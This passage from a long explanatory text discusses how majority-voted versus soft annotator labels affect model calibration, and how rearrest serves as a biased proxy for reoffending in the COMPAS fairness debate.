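and it is lowest when *p* = *q*. Training therefore moves the score for careless claimants towards 0.68 if five annotators vote on each file, and towards 0.98 if 101 do. If the agency trained on every annotator's label separately, *q* would be 0.60 however many it hired.

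When all similar files have a voted label of 1, *q* is 1 and the average loss is −ln *p*. The loss is 0.51 at a score of 0.60, 0.11 at 0.90 and 0.01 at 0.99, so a higher score always reduces it. This can happen even with a small panel if the same members vote on every file. If the panel is the three officials with narrow, middle and broad definitions of fraud, every careless claimant gets a 1, and the score approaches 1 even though one of the three officials thinks these claimants committed no fraud.

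The same arithmetic supports voting on questions of fact. If 101 annotators judge whether the claimant telephoned on 3 May, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right 98% of the time. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet argued for majority decisions on this basis. The high score is justified if the minority misread the file but misleading if they defined fraud differently, and you cannot tell from a table of votes which happened.

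Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) calculated how much voting inflates scores in *How many labelers do you have?* They assume that each labeler's chance of saying yes depends on the same weighted sum of a case's features. Given enough cases, a model trained on voted labels finds the right boundary between yes and no, but its weights are too large by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of labelers. With many labelers, quadrupling their number roughly doubles the logarithm of the odds, so a case with odds of 4 to 1 (a probability of 0.80) would move to about 16 to 1 (0.94). A model trained on all the individual labels recovers the correct probabilities if its assumptions are right.

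Voting has an advantage if those assumptions are wrong. Cheng and colleagues proved that, as labelers are added, a misspecified model trained on all the labels eventually stops locating the boundary more precisely, while one trained on votes keeps improving slowly. A team that only needs a yes or a no might therefore reasonably prefer votes, even though they inflate the model's probabilities.

The researchers also tested the theory on 108 photographs of two similar blue birds, each with 39 labels. Using all the labels gave better probabilities and fewer errors than using votes, but errors were counted against the labelers' answers, not the birds' actual species. On CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 labels each, the labelers were unanimous on more than 80% of the images, and the two methods hardly differed. Using all the labels did better when the researchers kept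 only the 441 images on which at most 90% of labelers agreed.

### Checking confidence against the vote

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 90% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.90 are correct. The most common measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A prediction normally counts as correct if it matches the voted label.

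*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) uses an imaginary ideal model to show the problem. The model predicts exactly what share of annotators would choose each label. Its top choice always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%. But if only 62% of annotators chose that label, the model's confidence is 0.62, so it counts as underconfident on the calibration test.

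ChaosNLI is a dataset in which 100 annotators judged whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its makers chose pairs of statements on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed. On part of this dataset, the ideal model had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary neural network for text. The ideal model could only reduce its error by becoming more certain than the annotators were.

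However, 0.62 is too low for predicting what the majority will say. If 62% of a large population favours an answer, a majority of 100 people drawn from it will almost certainly choose that answer. The right level of confidence depends on the event being predicted, and definitions of calibration often leave this open. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition under which an event with a probability of 70% should happen 70% of the time. The "event" could be that the model is right or that an annotator chooses the label. If a model gives three answers equal probabilities, a user cannot tell whether all three are reasonable readings or the model just doesn't know the answer.

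A correction that improves calibration on voted labels can worsen calibration against the annotators' own labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy dataset of points in three clusters. Annotators agree completely about the two outer clusters. In the middle one, 70% choose one class and 30% another, so the voted label is always the 70% class. The researchers trained a small neural network on the voted labels, then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the model's raw scores by a number *T* before turning them into probabilities. Values of *T* above 1 lower the model's confidence, and values below 1 raise it.

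Temperature scaling reduced the error against voted labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but increased the error against labels drawn at random from the annotator distribution from 6.26% to 9.64%. The best *T* for the voted labels was 0.62, which would raise a two-class score of 0.80 to about 0.90. Higher confidence fits the voted labels because the 70% class wins every vote in the middle cluster, so any doubt about it counts as underconfidence. But only 70% of annotators chose that class, so confidence close to 1 is about 30 percentage points too high against their labels. If the clusters are equally large, that averages 10 points across the dataset, close to the measured 9.64%. Two other standard corrections ended at 9.65% and 9.70%, so the fault was in the labels and not in temperature scaling.

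On real data, temperature scaling helped but did not go far enough. The networks began so overconfident that even fitting them to voted labels lowered their confidence. Tao and colleagues measured these errors against the annotator distribution:

| Data and model | No correction | *T* fitted to voted labels | *T* fitted to annotator distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.97% | 4.29% | 1.51% |
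| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 4.99% | 4.48% | 0.85% |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-Large | 27.79% | 10.55% | 3.22% |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 35.97% | 11.63% | 3.45% |

More flexible corrections did not help when they used voted labels. One that chose a separate temperature for each case left an error of 13.09% on the last model, more than the single temperature did. Using one randomly chosen annotator's label per case worked about as well as using the full distribution. A random annotator can disagree with the majority, so labels chosen this way preserve the disagreement across thousands of cases, while a vote of 50 people removes most of it.

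These averages can hide large errors on individual cases. After temperature scaling with voted labels, the models' confidence on ChaosNLI still differed from the annotators' shares by an average of 19 to 25 percentage points per case. Baan and colleagues had similarly found that scaling cut RoBERTa's calibration error against the majority from 0.14 to 0.03, but reduced the average distance between its probabilities and the annotators' shares only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling left fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer that matched the annotators exactly.

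### Training on the disagreement

A more direct remedy is soft-label training, which trains the model on the distribution of annotators' labels. If 60 of 100 annotators label an item 1, its training label is 0.60, and cross-entropy loss on that item is lowest when the model predicts 0.60.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared soft labels with voted ones on ChaosNLI, on judgments of politeness, and on 1,103 CIFAR-10H photographs chosen to include many disputed ones. Soft labels brought the models' predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on all three. The reduction in KL divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, works out at 13% on ChaosNLI, 16% on politeness and 32% on the photographs, although the paper gives 32% as the average. Accuracy rose from 51.75% to 55.30% on ChaosNLI and did not change significantly on the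 other two.

Soft labels also give a model information about which cases people dispute. Label smoothing, a simpler alternative, can lower average confidence to a sensible level, but it lacks this information because it moves the same fraction of every label's probability to the other classes. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement was 0.64 with soft labels, compared with 0.45 to 0.49 across five strengths of smoothing.

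Which model appears better calibrated can depend on the labels used to test it. In the same experiment, calibration error against majority labels was 0.098 for the model trained on soft labels and 0.036 for the one trained on voted labels. A similar measure against the annotators gave 0.031 for the soft-label model and 0.090 for the voted-label model. A team that ran only the standard test, against majority labels, would have rejected the soft-label model even though it better reflected the annotators' disagreement.

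Most datasets have too few annotators for this to work well. In the experiment, about ten annotators per case gave most of the improvement in matching the distribution, but the model needed 20 to 50 to reach its best performance at identifying disputed cases. Many datasets have three to five. If a population divides 60 to 40, three randomly chosen people will all agree 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), so a contested case often looks clear. Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (*Crowd-Calibrator*, 2024) trained hate-speech models on posts with one to five labels each. Soft labels slightly improved calibration, but the models often remained highly confident about disputed posts.

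Singh and colleagues make the stronger claim that when annotators legitimately disagree, the annotation distribution is the correct target and not a noisy estimate of it. This fits politeness fairly well, since how people perceive a message is much of what politeness is. It does not fit a blurred photograph of an animal that was either a cat or a dog, where a 60–40 split only reflects how hard the animal is to see. If annotators disagree about whether carelessness is fraud, the split, like the average of the three officials' labels, only shows how many of them use each definition. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) takes the annotator distribution as given and studies only how to present it to a model during training.

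### Individual annotators, juries and abstention

A soft label of 0.60 does not show who disagreed. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) argues that classifier designers usually need to know this. It cites an earlier result in which the AUC of a toxic-comment detector fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the test properly counted the labels of people outside the majority.

Their system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. The person running it specifies a jury, for example six men and six women split evenly among four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts each one's answer and combines the answers into a verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

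Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. The moderators' juries contained 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the juries implied by the original dataset, and changed 14% of the classifications. Their model also predicted individual jurors' ratings better than a standard model did, with an average error of 0.62 points compared with 1.05.

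The system requires its user to choose whose judgment counts, and it shows how that choice affects the results. A benefit agency could compare a jury of auditors with a jury of welfare advisers and see which claimants' status changed. But the system does not determine which jury the agency should use. The agency can also only choose jurors from the people who labeled the original data, so if none of them were welfare advisers, it could not put welfare advisers on a jury.

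Khurana and colleagues let the system abstain instead. They train one model on voted labels and a second to estimate how a crowd's labels would divide. If the two models' probabilities are far apart, the system makes no prediction. They found that this matched existing abstention methods on hate speech and did better at judging whether one statement follows from another.

Distance alone does not always identify a disputed case. If the model and the estimated crowd both favour "fraud" by 60 to 40, the distance between them is zero and the prediction goes through. The researchers therefore also tried a version that penalizes uncertain predictions. Abstaining prevents an automatic decision in a disputed case, but a caseworker at the agency then has to decide it using their own definition of fraud.

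### When better confidence does not bring accuracy

HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, each labeled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that 42.6% of the disputed posts in HateXplain's test set were boundary cases, where all three annotators saw harm but disagreed about whether the post was hate speech or merely offensive.

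They trained three versions of the language model BERT. One used voted labels, another used soft labels, and the third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and used their average as its prediction.

| Result on the test set | Voted labels | Soft labels | Separate annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when annotators agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on boundary cases | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
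| Average confidence in wrong answers on boundary cases | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

The methods that preserved disagreement made the model less confident in its errors on boundary cases, but did not make it more accurate. Muhumuza and colleagues say this improved the model's calibration. Their evidence does not establish this, because a model that became less confident about everything would also be less confident when wrong.

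Low accuracy on these posts may not be the models' fault. Every boundary case has a two-to-one vote. Suppose that in the wider population, a share *p* of people would call a post offensive and the rest would call it hate speech. Given a two-to-one split, the chance that "offensive" won is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) / [3*p*²(1 − *p*) + 3*p*(1 − *p*)²] = *p*

If the population divides 60 to 40, a model that always chose the more popular answer would match the voted label on only 60% of such posts. Nobody knows the real shares for HateXplain, but accuracies of 55% to 61% are what we'd expect if many of these labels depended on which three people happened to see the post.

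The dataset offers some evidence that the annotators disagreed about the category rather than misread the posts. They highlighted the words that justified their labels. For 73.1% of the pairs who labelled a boundary case differently, the words both annotators highlighted made up at least 30% of the words either highlighted, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Annotators who chose the same label did not overlap significantly more. This makes inattention less likely but does not rule out misreading, since two people can highlight the same slur while one misses that the writer was quoting it. The researchers accept that with only three annotators per post, they cannot separate differences in the annotators' thresholds from noise.

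They also did not test jury learning, because HateXplain lacks the necessary information about its annotators. Averaging the outputs turns individual judgments back into a single crowd opinion, which may be why minority views had so little influence. Khurana and colleagues, who used HateXplain in their own experiment, merged "hate speech" with "offensive" to match another dataset, which removed the boundary between the two labels.

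Errors on disputed cases may not matter much. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, argue that if annotators vote 6–4 on whether a comment is toxic, either label is defensible, while an error after a 10–0 vote is a clear failure. They weight each error by the absolute value of ln[(yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1)], which is 2.40 for a 10–0 vote and 0.34 for a 6–4 vote. On a large set of online comments, a simple model had an error rate of 5.3% but a weighted error of only 1.8%, so most of its mistakes involved disputed comments.

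This correction is useful for a team that would otherwise spend its effort on cases no model could get "right". It is less convincing for the benefit office, because annotators' agreement measures how settled a label is, not how much is at stake in a decision. An investigation is no easier for a claimant when caseworkers were divided over whether to call her a fraud. Their disagreement may even be a reason for more care, because she is accused under a definition that many informed people reject.

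### Who labeled the files, and with what instructions

An annotator distribution sounds more objective than a single label, but it still comes from a particular group of people following particular instructions. Suppose that 80% of auditors and 30% of prosecutors count carelessness as fraud. The same careless claimant would get very different labels from different pools:

| Annotators hired | Soft label | Voted label with 101 annotators |
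|---|---|---|
| 90% auditors, 10% prosecutors | 0.75 | Almost certainly 1 |
| Half and half | 0.55 | Probably 1 |
| 10% auditors, 90% prosecutors | 0.35 | Almost certainly 0 |

A model could be perfectly calibrated to any of these pools. The even mixture gives 0.55, which describes neither profession. Baan and colleagues similarly note that when researchers assume a single human distribution, the overall figure may not represent any of the groups within it. They also list factors that researchers rarely control, including how annotators are recruited, what they are paid for and what guidelines they receive.

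Annotation guidelines affect the labels even if the annotators stay the same. Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguished descriptive projects, which encourage annotators to apply their own understanding of a category, from prescriptive ones, which tell them to apply a single definition. If the agency asks "Would you call this fraud?", annotators will disagree about careless claimants. If its guide states that fraud requires intent, nearly all of them will label these claimants 0, and any remaining disagreement will come from mistakes or unclear evidence. The soft label might fall from 0.55 to 0.02 without any annotator changing their mind about what "fraud" means.

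Both kinds of data are useful if people know which kind they have. Prescriptive labels can show how a stated rule applies, and descriptive labels can show how a stated population uses a word. An agency misinterprets its data when it collects descriptive labels and treats 0.55 as the probability that the claimant broke a rule, or when it collects prescriptive labels and treats the annotators' agreement as evidence that the category is clear.

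Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be fixed before training. They suggest replacing the choice between "hate speech" and "offensive" with a graded scale of harm, and recruiting annotators from the communities that the posts target. Someone would still have to decide which score justifies removing a post, just as someone has to set a boundary on the visibility ratings for Mount Fuji. Recruiting from targeted communities changes whose threshold the labels reflect. The researchers acknowledge that it also exposes annotators to abuse directed at them and doesn't settle who can speak for a community.

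### Wrong definitions and missing outcomes

Annotators can at least read the file that they label. When a label records a later event instead, it can mislead even if everyone agrees about the category. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, use a causal diagram to separate the ways in which this happens. It has five main elements, here with examples from the benefit office:

- X is what the model can use, such as payment history.
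- Z is what only the caseworker knows, such as how the claimant sounded on the telephone.
- D is the decision, such as whether to investigate or send a warning.
- Y* is the outcome that the office cares about, such as deceit.
- Y is the recorded proxy, the "fraud" column.

Arrows run from X and Z to D because both inform the decision. If the decision can affect what happens or what the office records, arrows also run from D to Y* and Y. Guerdan and colleagues use "target variable bias" for any systematic difference between the outcome people care about and its proxy in the data, and they identify five sources of it.

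| Source | Example at the benefit office | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The column records lateness, but the office cares about deceit | A label that follows a stated definition of deceit |
| Selective labels | Only investigated claimants have a finding | Investigating a random sample |
| Selection bias | Caseworkers investigated self-employed claimants more often | A random sample, or an adjustment for recorded reasons |
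| Intervention effects | A warning made some claimants report jobs they would have hidden | Comparing claimants with and without warnings, ideally assigned at random |
| Confounding | Caseworkers warned people who sounded evasive and kept no record of it | Recording the impression, or assigning warnings at random |

Of these problems, only outcome measurement error concerns the definition of the category. The pneumonia model gave asthmatic patients low risk scores because of an intervention effect. The coeliac disease project and the study of coma patients had selective labels. Selection bias can also make a fraud model's test scores misleading if the investigated files are unrepresentative.

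A label can have several of these problems at once, and fixing one may not fix the others. If the office investigated a random sample of claimants, it would learn about people whom caseworkers had always ignored. But if its investigators kept entering a 1 for every report more than 30 days late, the new labels would still measure lateness, though in a more representative group. Similarly, if the office only improved the definition, it would learn nothing about claimants whom nobody investigated.

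Labeling online comments avoids most of these problems. A moderator's decision to remove a comment does not change whether the text is toxic, so the diagram has no arrow from D to Y*. Measurement error remains, and Guerdan and colleagues note that ratings can vary with who the annotators are, the context and the wording of the task.

They divide the work of building a model into two steps. A measurement model specifies how the available data stand in for Y*, and a prediction model then learns to predict the result from X. Developers can test the prediction model on held-out cases, but they can't test the measurement model that way because no dataset contains Y*. Often they never state a measurement model and use Y as if it were Y*.

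Even an otherwise complete diagram has only one target variable, Y*, which is too few for a contested category. If officials disagree about whether fraud requires intent, the diagram needs at least two, one for deceit alone and one that also includes carelessness. The same label column could be a good proxy for one but a poor proxy for the other. Random investigations could show how well the column tracks each target if the office has its investigators record intent and carelessness separately.

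## Recidivism: when rearrest stands for reoffending

A benefit office can check its labels by investigating a random sample of claimants, but a court can't check this way whether a released defendant committed another crime, because nobody can reconstruct everything a person did over two years. Victims often don't report crimes either, and in 2019 police heard about only two in five violent ones. Researchers and makers of risk tools therefore rely on police, court and prison records. "Recidivism", the usual word for a return to crime, can refer to any of these records, which give very different figures for the same people.

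### One group of prisoners, six recidivism rates

The Bureau of Justice Statistics, the US Justice Department's statistical agency, measures recidivism using a starting event such as release from prison, a measure of failure, and a follow-up period. In *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 30 States in 2005*, Durose, Cooper and Snyder applied six measures of failure to 404,638 people who left state prisons that year.

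| What counts as recidivism | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 67.8% | 76.6% |
| Arrest that a court went on to adjudicate | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| Arrest that ended in conviction | 45.2% | 55.4% |
| Conviction with a jail or prison sentence | 36.2% | 44.9% |
| Conviction with a prison sentence | 22.0% | 28.2% |
| Return to prison, with or without a new conviction | 49.7% | 55.1% |

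The arrest figures cover 30 states, the next four rows cover 29, and the last row covers 23, so small differences between rows mean little. The large differences come from the definitions. Each measure adds a condition from the first row to the fifth, and the rate falls by two thirds overall. It rises again in the last row because prisons also take people back for technical violations, such as failing a drug test or missing an appointment with a parole officer. People disagree about whether a missed appointment is a return to crime. Durose and colleagues think return to prison is probably the measure researchers use most for released prisoners.

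The type of crime counted matters just as much. Within five years, police had arrested 76.6% of the group at least once, but only 28.6% for a violent offence. The larger figure includes arrests for violating probation or parole, and a quarter of the group had at least one of these. The categories also depend on local recording practices. When police arrest a parolee for burglary, some agencies record a burglary, some a parole violation and some both.

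The follow-up period is a stipulation, like the benefit office's 30 days. Police had arrested 43.4% of the 2005 group within one year and, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *5 OUT OF 6 STATE PRISONERS WERE ARRESTED WITHIN 9 YEARS* (2018), about 83% within nine. For a later group, the bureau's *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 34 States in 2012* (2021) gives 62% arrested within three years, and 71% arrested and 46% returned to prison within five. The bureau has still not settled on one definition. Its online tool, announced in January in *View the redesigned and updated RPE tool* (2026), reports arrests, convictions and returns to prison separately.

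Even when the definition of rearrest stays fixed, changes in record-keeping can alter what the rearrest rate measures. In 12 states that took part in both studies, police arrested 66.9% of prisoners released in 1994 and 69.3% of those released in 2005 within three years of release. After Durose and colleagues adjusted for the later group's age and offences, its figure rose to 71.6%. But police had begun reporting more minor offences during those years, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from a change in behaviour. The rate of arrest for violence, which agencies had always recorded more fully, barely changed (21.3% and 21.8%).

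### COMPAS and the dispute over fairness

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire and official records. Scores of 1 to 4 are low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), has described what the recidivism score predicts in several ways. In its guide for practitioners, the company referred to "a new misdemeanor or felony offense within two years". Northpointe's *FAQ Document* describes the outcome used to build the scale as any misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years. In a 2009 study, the company counted only a "finger-printable arrest" that led to a charge and a court filing.

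An unreported burglary counts as recidivism only under the first description. If an innocent person is arrested and prosecutors drop the case, that counts only under the second. Only the last two descriptions could serve as training labels, because no dataset records every offence people commit. Scales also differ in the time window and type of crime they cover. The *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017), used in Michigan, describes a separate score for the likelihood of arrest for a violent felony within three years.

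In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested the main COMPAS score in Broward County, Florida, where courts used it mostly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism but left out traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court hearing. The Bureau of Justice Statistics does count arrests for missing a hearing. ProPublica found matching errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. Ordinary methods for correcting label noise are suited to this kind of error.

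ProPublica treated medium and high scores as predictions of recidivism. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants had received such a score. Among those with a new arrest, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants had received a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that a medium or high score meant much the same for both groups, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants who received one were later rearrested.

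Both sets of figures are correct for ProPublica's file, and researchers soon proved that such a conflict is unavoidable when groups have different rearrest rates. Let *p* be a group's rearrest rate, PPV the share of higher-scored people who have a new arrest, FNR the share of rearrested people with low scores, and FPR the share of people without a new arrest who scored higher. Then

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

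If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups, the group with the larger *p* must have the larger FPR. In this file *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

Every term in the formula refers to rearrest. ProPublica counted a Black defendant as wrongly scored high if its reporters found no new arrest, and Northpointe counted a White defendant as correctly scored low on the same basis. Some of these people will have committed crimes that no one connected to them. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which comparison makes a tool fair, but neither comparison shows whether the tool was fair as a predictor of crime.

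### The defendants who should not have been in the file

Researchers have since tested many fairness methods on ProPublica's data, mostly without checking how it was put together. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) plotted the dates when defendants were scored and found a mistake. ProPublica's arrest records ended on 1 April 2016, so it could follow defendants for two years only if they were scored by 1 April 2014. The reporters applied that cutoff to people with no new arrest, but kept anyone rearrested within two years, regardless of when they were scored. A defendant scored in December 2014 was therefore included only if they had been rearrested.

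There were 998 such people among the 7,214 in the file. Removing them changes the results as follows:

| | ProPublica's file | With the same cutoff for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| New arrest within two years | 3,251 (45.1%) | 2,253 (36.2%) |
| Higher scores followed by a new arrest (PPV) | 61% | 52% |
| Low scores followed by no new arrest | 69% | 76% |
| Higher scores among people with no new arrest (FPR) | 32.3% | 32.3% |
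| Low scores among people with a new arrest (FNR) | 37.4% | 37.3% |

The arithmetic is correct. The false positive rate can't change, because it is calculated only from people without a new arrest, and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate hardly changes, because the 998 defendants it does remove had nearly the same mix of scores as the other rearrested defendants. ProPublica's main finding about race therefore still holds. The figures Northpointe relied on fall to 55% for Black and 49% for White defendants, and the gap between them widens slightly. Barenstein notes that Northpointe used the same file in its reply without noticing the error.

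Each of the 998 had a new arrest within two years, so checking the labels against court records would have found no errors.

### Equal offending, unequal arrests

Even if the data file were assembled without error, arrests would still differ from offences. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 defendants, 400 commit one more crime within two years. Police arrest half of these offenders in group A and three quarters in group B, and they never arrest an innocent person.

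| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Commit another crime | 400 (40%) | 400 (40%) |
| Have a new arrest | 200 | 300 |
| Score that is perfectly calibrated to rearrest | 20% | 30% |
| Reoffenders among people with no new arrest | 200 of 800 | 100 of 700 |

If a court detains everyone with a score above 25%, it will hold all of group B and release all of group A, although the two groups are equally likely to reoffend. The scores would still pass a calibration test, since exactly 20% of group A and 30% of group B have new arrests. A score of 40% for everyone, which is the true rate of reoffending, would fail the same test because it is 20 points above the rearrest rate for group A and 10 points above the rate for group B. A developer who lowered the scores to match the rearrest rates would create the disparity in detention.

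Dividing each group's rearrest rate by the fraction of its reoffenders who are arrested gives a reoffending rate of 40% in both groups (20% divided by one half, and 30% divided by three quarters). This is the usual label-noise correction with no false positives. It requires knowing those arrest fractions, which cannot be determined from the rearrest column.

In the example, rearrest is least accurate for people who offend once. If each crime independently leads to arrest with probability *q*, the chance of at least one arrest after *n* crimes is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. After five crimes that is 97% in group A and more than 99% in group B, so rearrest identifies frequent offenders in both groups almost equally well. Criminologists have found that the most frequent offenders tend to have a lower chance of arrest for each crime, so rearrest identifies them less reliably in reality than in this calculation.

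### Who gets arrested for a violent crime

Researchers need records of crimes that did not lead to an arrest to see how far real arrest rates differ. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, used the National Incident-Based Reporting System, in which police agencies record the crimes they know about along with details such as the offender's apparent race. Their sample was about 3.5 million violent incidents from 2007 to 2016 in the 16 states that reported all their crime data through the system in 2014. Each incident had a single victim and a single offender, each recorded as Black or White.

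Overall, 56% of incidents with a White offender led to an arrest, compared with 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap varied by offence:

| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
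| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

Much of the gap comes from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of the Tennessee incidents with a Black offender and 5% of those with a White one, so its low arrest rate reduces the statewide rate for Black offenders far more than the rate for White offenders. Detroit has the same effect in Michigan, with 20% of its simple assaults leading to an arrest, compared with 43% in the rest of the state.

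Location doesn't explain the whole gap. In South Carolina the gap was large both in the main cities and outside them, and in many states a smaller gap remained within individual police agencies. Fogliato and colleagues also fitted a regression that accounted for the weapon, injuries, the victim's relationship to the offender and other details. In this model, White offenders had slightly higher odds of arrest for assault and noticeably higher odds for robbery. But the association between being White and being arrested was positive when the victim was White and weaker or even negative when the victim was Black, so no single number describes the effect of race. The researchers conclude that the model is misspecified and draw no causal conclusion from it.

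They offer two main explanations for the low arrest rates in areas with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into solving less serious crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police after years of heavy or abusive policing may be less willing to help them. The data cannot separate these explanations because they don't record why a case went unsolved. Mandatory arrest laws for domestic violence and different recording practices may also contribute.

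The direction of the gap may surprise readers who know the COMPAS debate, where the usual worry is that police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. Criminologists had already found a gap in the same direction in a smaller study from 2003. This gap is compatible with that worry because police learn of different crimes in different ways. They usually learn of a robbery because a victim reports it, and an arrest then depends on whether they find the robber. Often no one reports drug and traffic offences, so police find the ones they look for, in the places where they look. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which White Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. The violent-crime figures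 are therefore no evidence that drug arrests are unbiased. A label such as "any misdemeanor or felony arrest" mixes both kinds of offence, so its overall bias could run in either direction.

The 16-state figures have other limitations. They leave out crimes that nobody reported, so the true share of violent crimes that lead to an arrest must be lower. The system mostly records Hispanic people as White. Some agencies may also not report incidents that ended without an arrest, which would inflate their arrest rates.

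The differences between offences matter even if we ignore race. Suppose two White men each have a 40% chance of committing one more crime, a rape for the first man and an aggravated assault for the second. At the rates in the table, their chances of rearrest are about 11% and 25%. A tool trained on rearrest would rate the first man as much safer than the second.

### How much hidden reoffending would change the verdict?

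Nobody knows how many people in ProPublica's file reoffended without an arrest. In a 2020 sensitivity analysis, Fogliato and colleagues ask how the fairness results would change under different assumptions about these "hidden recidivists". They use α for the share of a group who are hidden recidivists and make no assumption about which members they are.

For simplicity, they suppose that police arrested every Black reoffender and no innocent people. They set α at 0.12 for White defendants because adding 12 percentage points to the White rearrest rate of 39% makes the reoffending rates of the two groups equal. Some researchers had suggested that the gap in error rates was only a by-product of different rearrest rates. If so, we might expect the gap to disappear when both groups reoffend at the same rate.

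ProPublica's file has 2,454 White defendants, so α = 0.12 means about 294 hidden recidivists. All of them are among the 1,488 with no new arrest, of whom 349 had medium or high scores. If *h* of the 294 had such scores, the true false positive rate is (349 − *h*) / (1,488 − 294). The other measures work similarly, and the results depend heavily on *h*:

| White defendants, by assumption about the 294 | FPR | FNR | PPV |
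|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden recidivists (as observed) | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| All had low scores | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| Scored like White defendants with a new arrest | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| All had medium or high scores | 5% | 37% | 94% |
| *Black defendants, as observed* | *45%* | *28%* | *63%* |

No value of *h* eliminates the gap in either error rate. If hidden recidivists had the same mix of scores as White defendants with a new arrest, the gap in false positive rates would grow from 21 points to 29. This would also weaken Northpointe's defence, because White defendants with a medium or high score would have a 77% chance of reoffending, compared with 63% for Black defendants with such a score.

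These results follow from assumptions and are not estimates. The analysis assumes equal reoffending and assumes that White offenders escape arrest more often. The second assumption is plausible for drug offences, but the 16-state data show the opposite for assault and robbery. The analysis also uses ProPublica's uncorrected file, although this matters little, since the racial gap in rearrest is about 13 points after Barenstein's correction. The exercise does establish that a fairly small amount of hidden reoffending can overturn a finding of fairness, and that the rearrest data cannot rule out that amount.

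The gap between rearrest and reoffending can also make a tool look less accurate than it is. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission found that a tool it had built seemed to overestimate the risk of White offenders. If police there were less likely to catch White reoffenders than others, the scores might have been too high for rearrest but about right for reoffending.

### When another predictor makes the score worse

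Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that when the label is a proxy, adding a feature can improve a model's prediction of rearrest while worsening its prediction of reoffending. Developers therefore risk making a model worse when they give it every feature they have, as they often do on the theory that more information can only help.

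The main example is the neighbourhood a person lives in. In two hypothetical districts, residents commit an average of four crimes each over some period, though some commit more and some fewer. Police make an arrest for half of the crimes in the first district and a fifth in the second. Two people, one from each district, each have two past arrests.

In the first district, two arrests are exactly what an average resident would have, so our best guess is that this person is average. In the second, an average resident would have only 0.8 arrests, so someone with two has probably committed more crimes than most. If the number of crimes follows a Poisson distribution and people's crime rates follow a gamma distribution with mean 4 and variance 4, the expected number of future crimes is

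(4 + past arrests) / (1 + chance of arrest per crime)

| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
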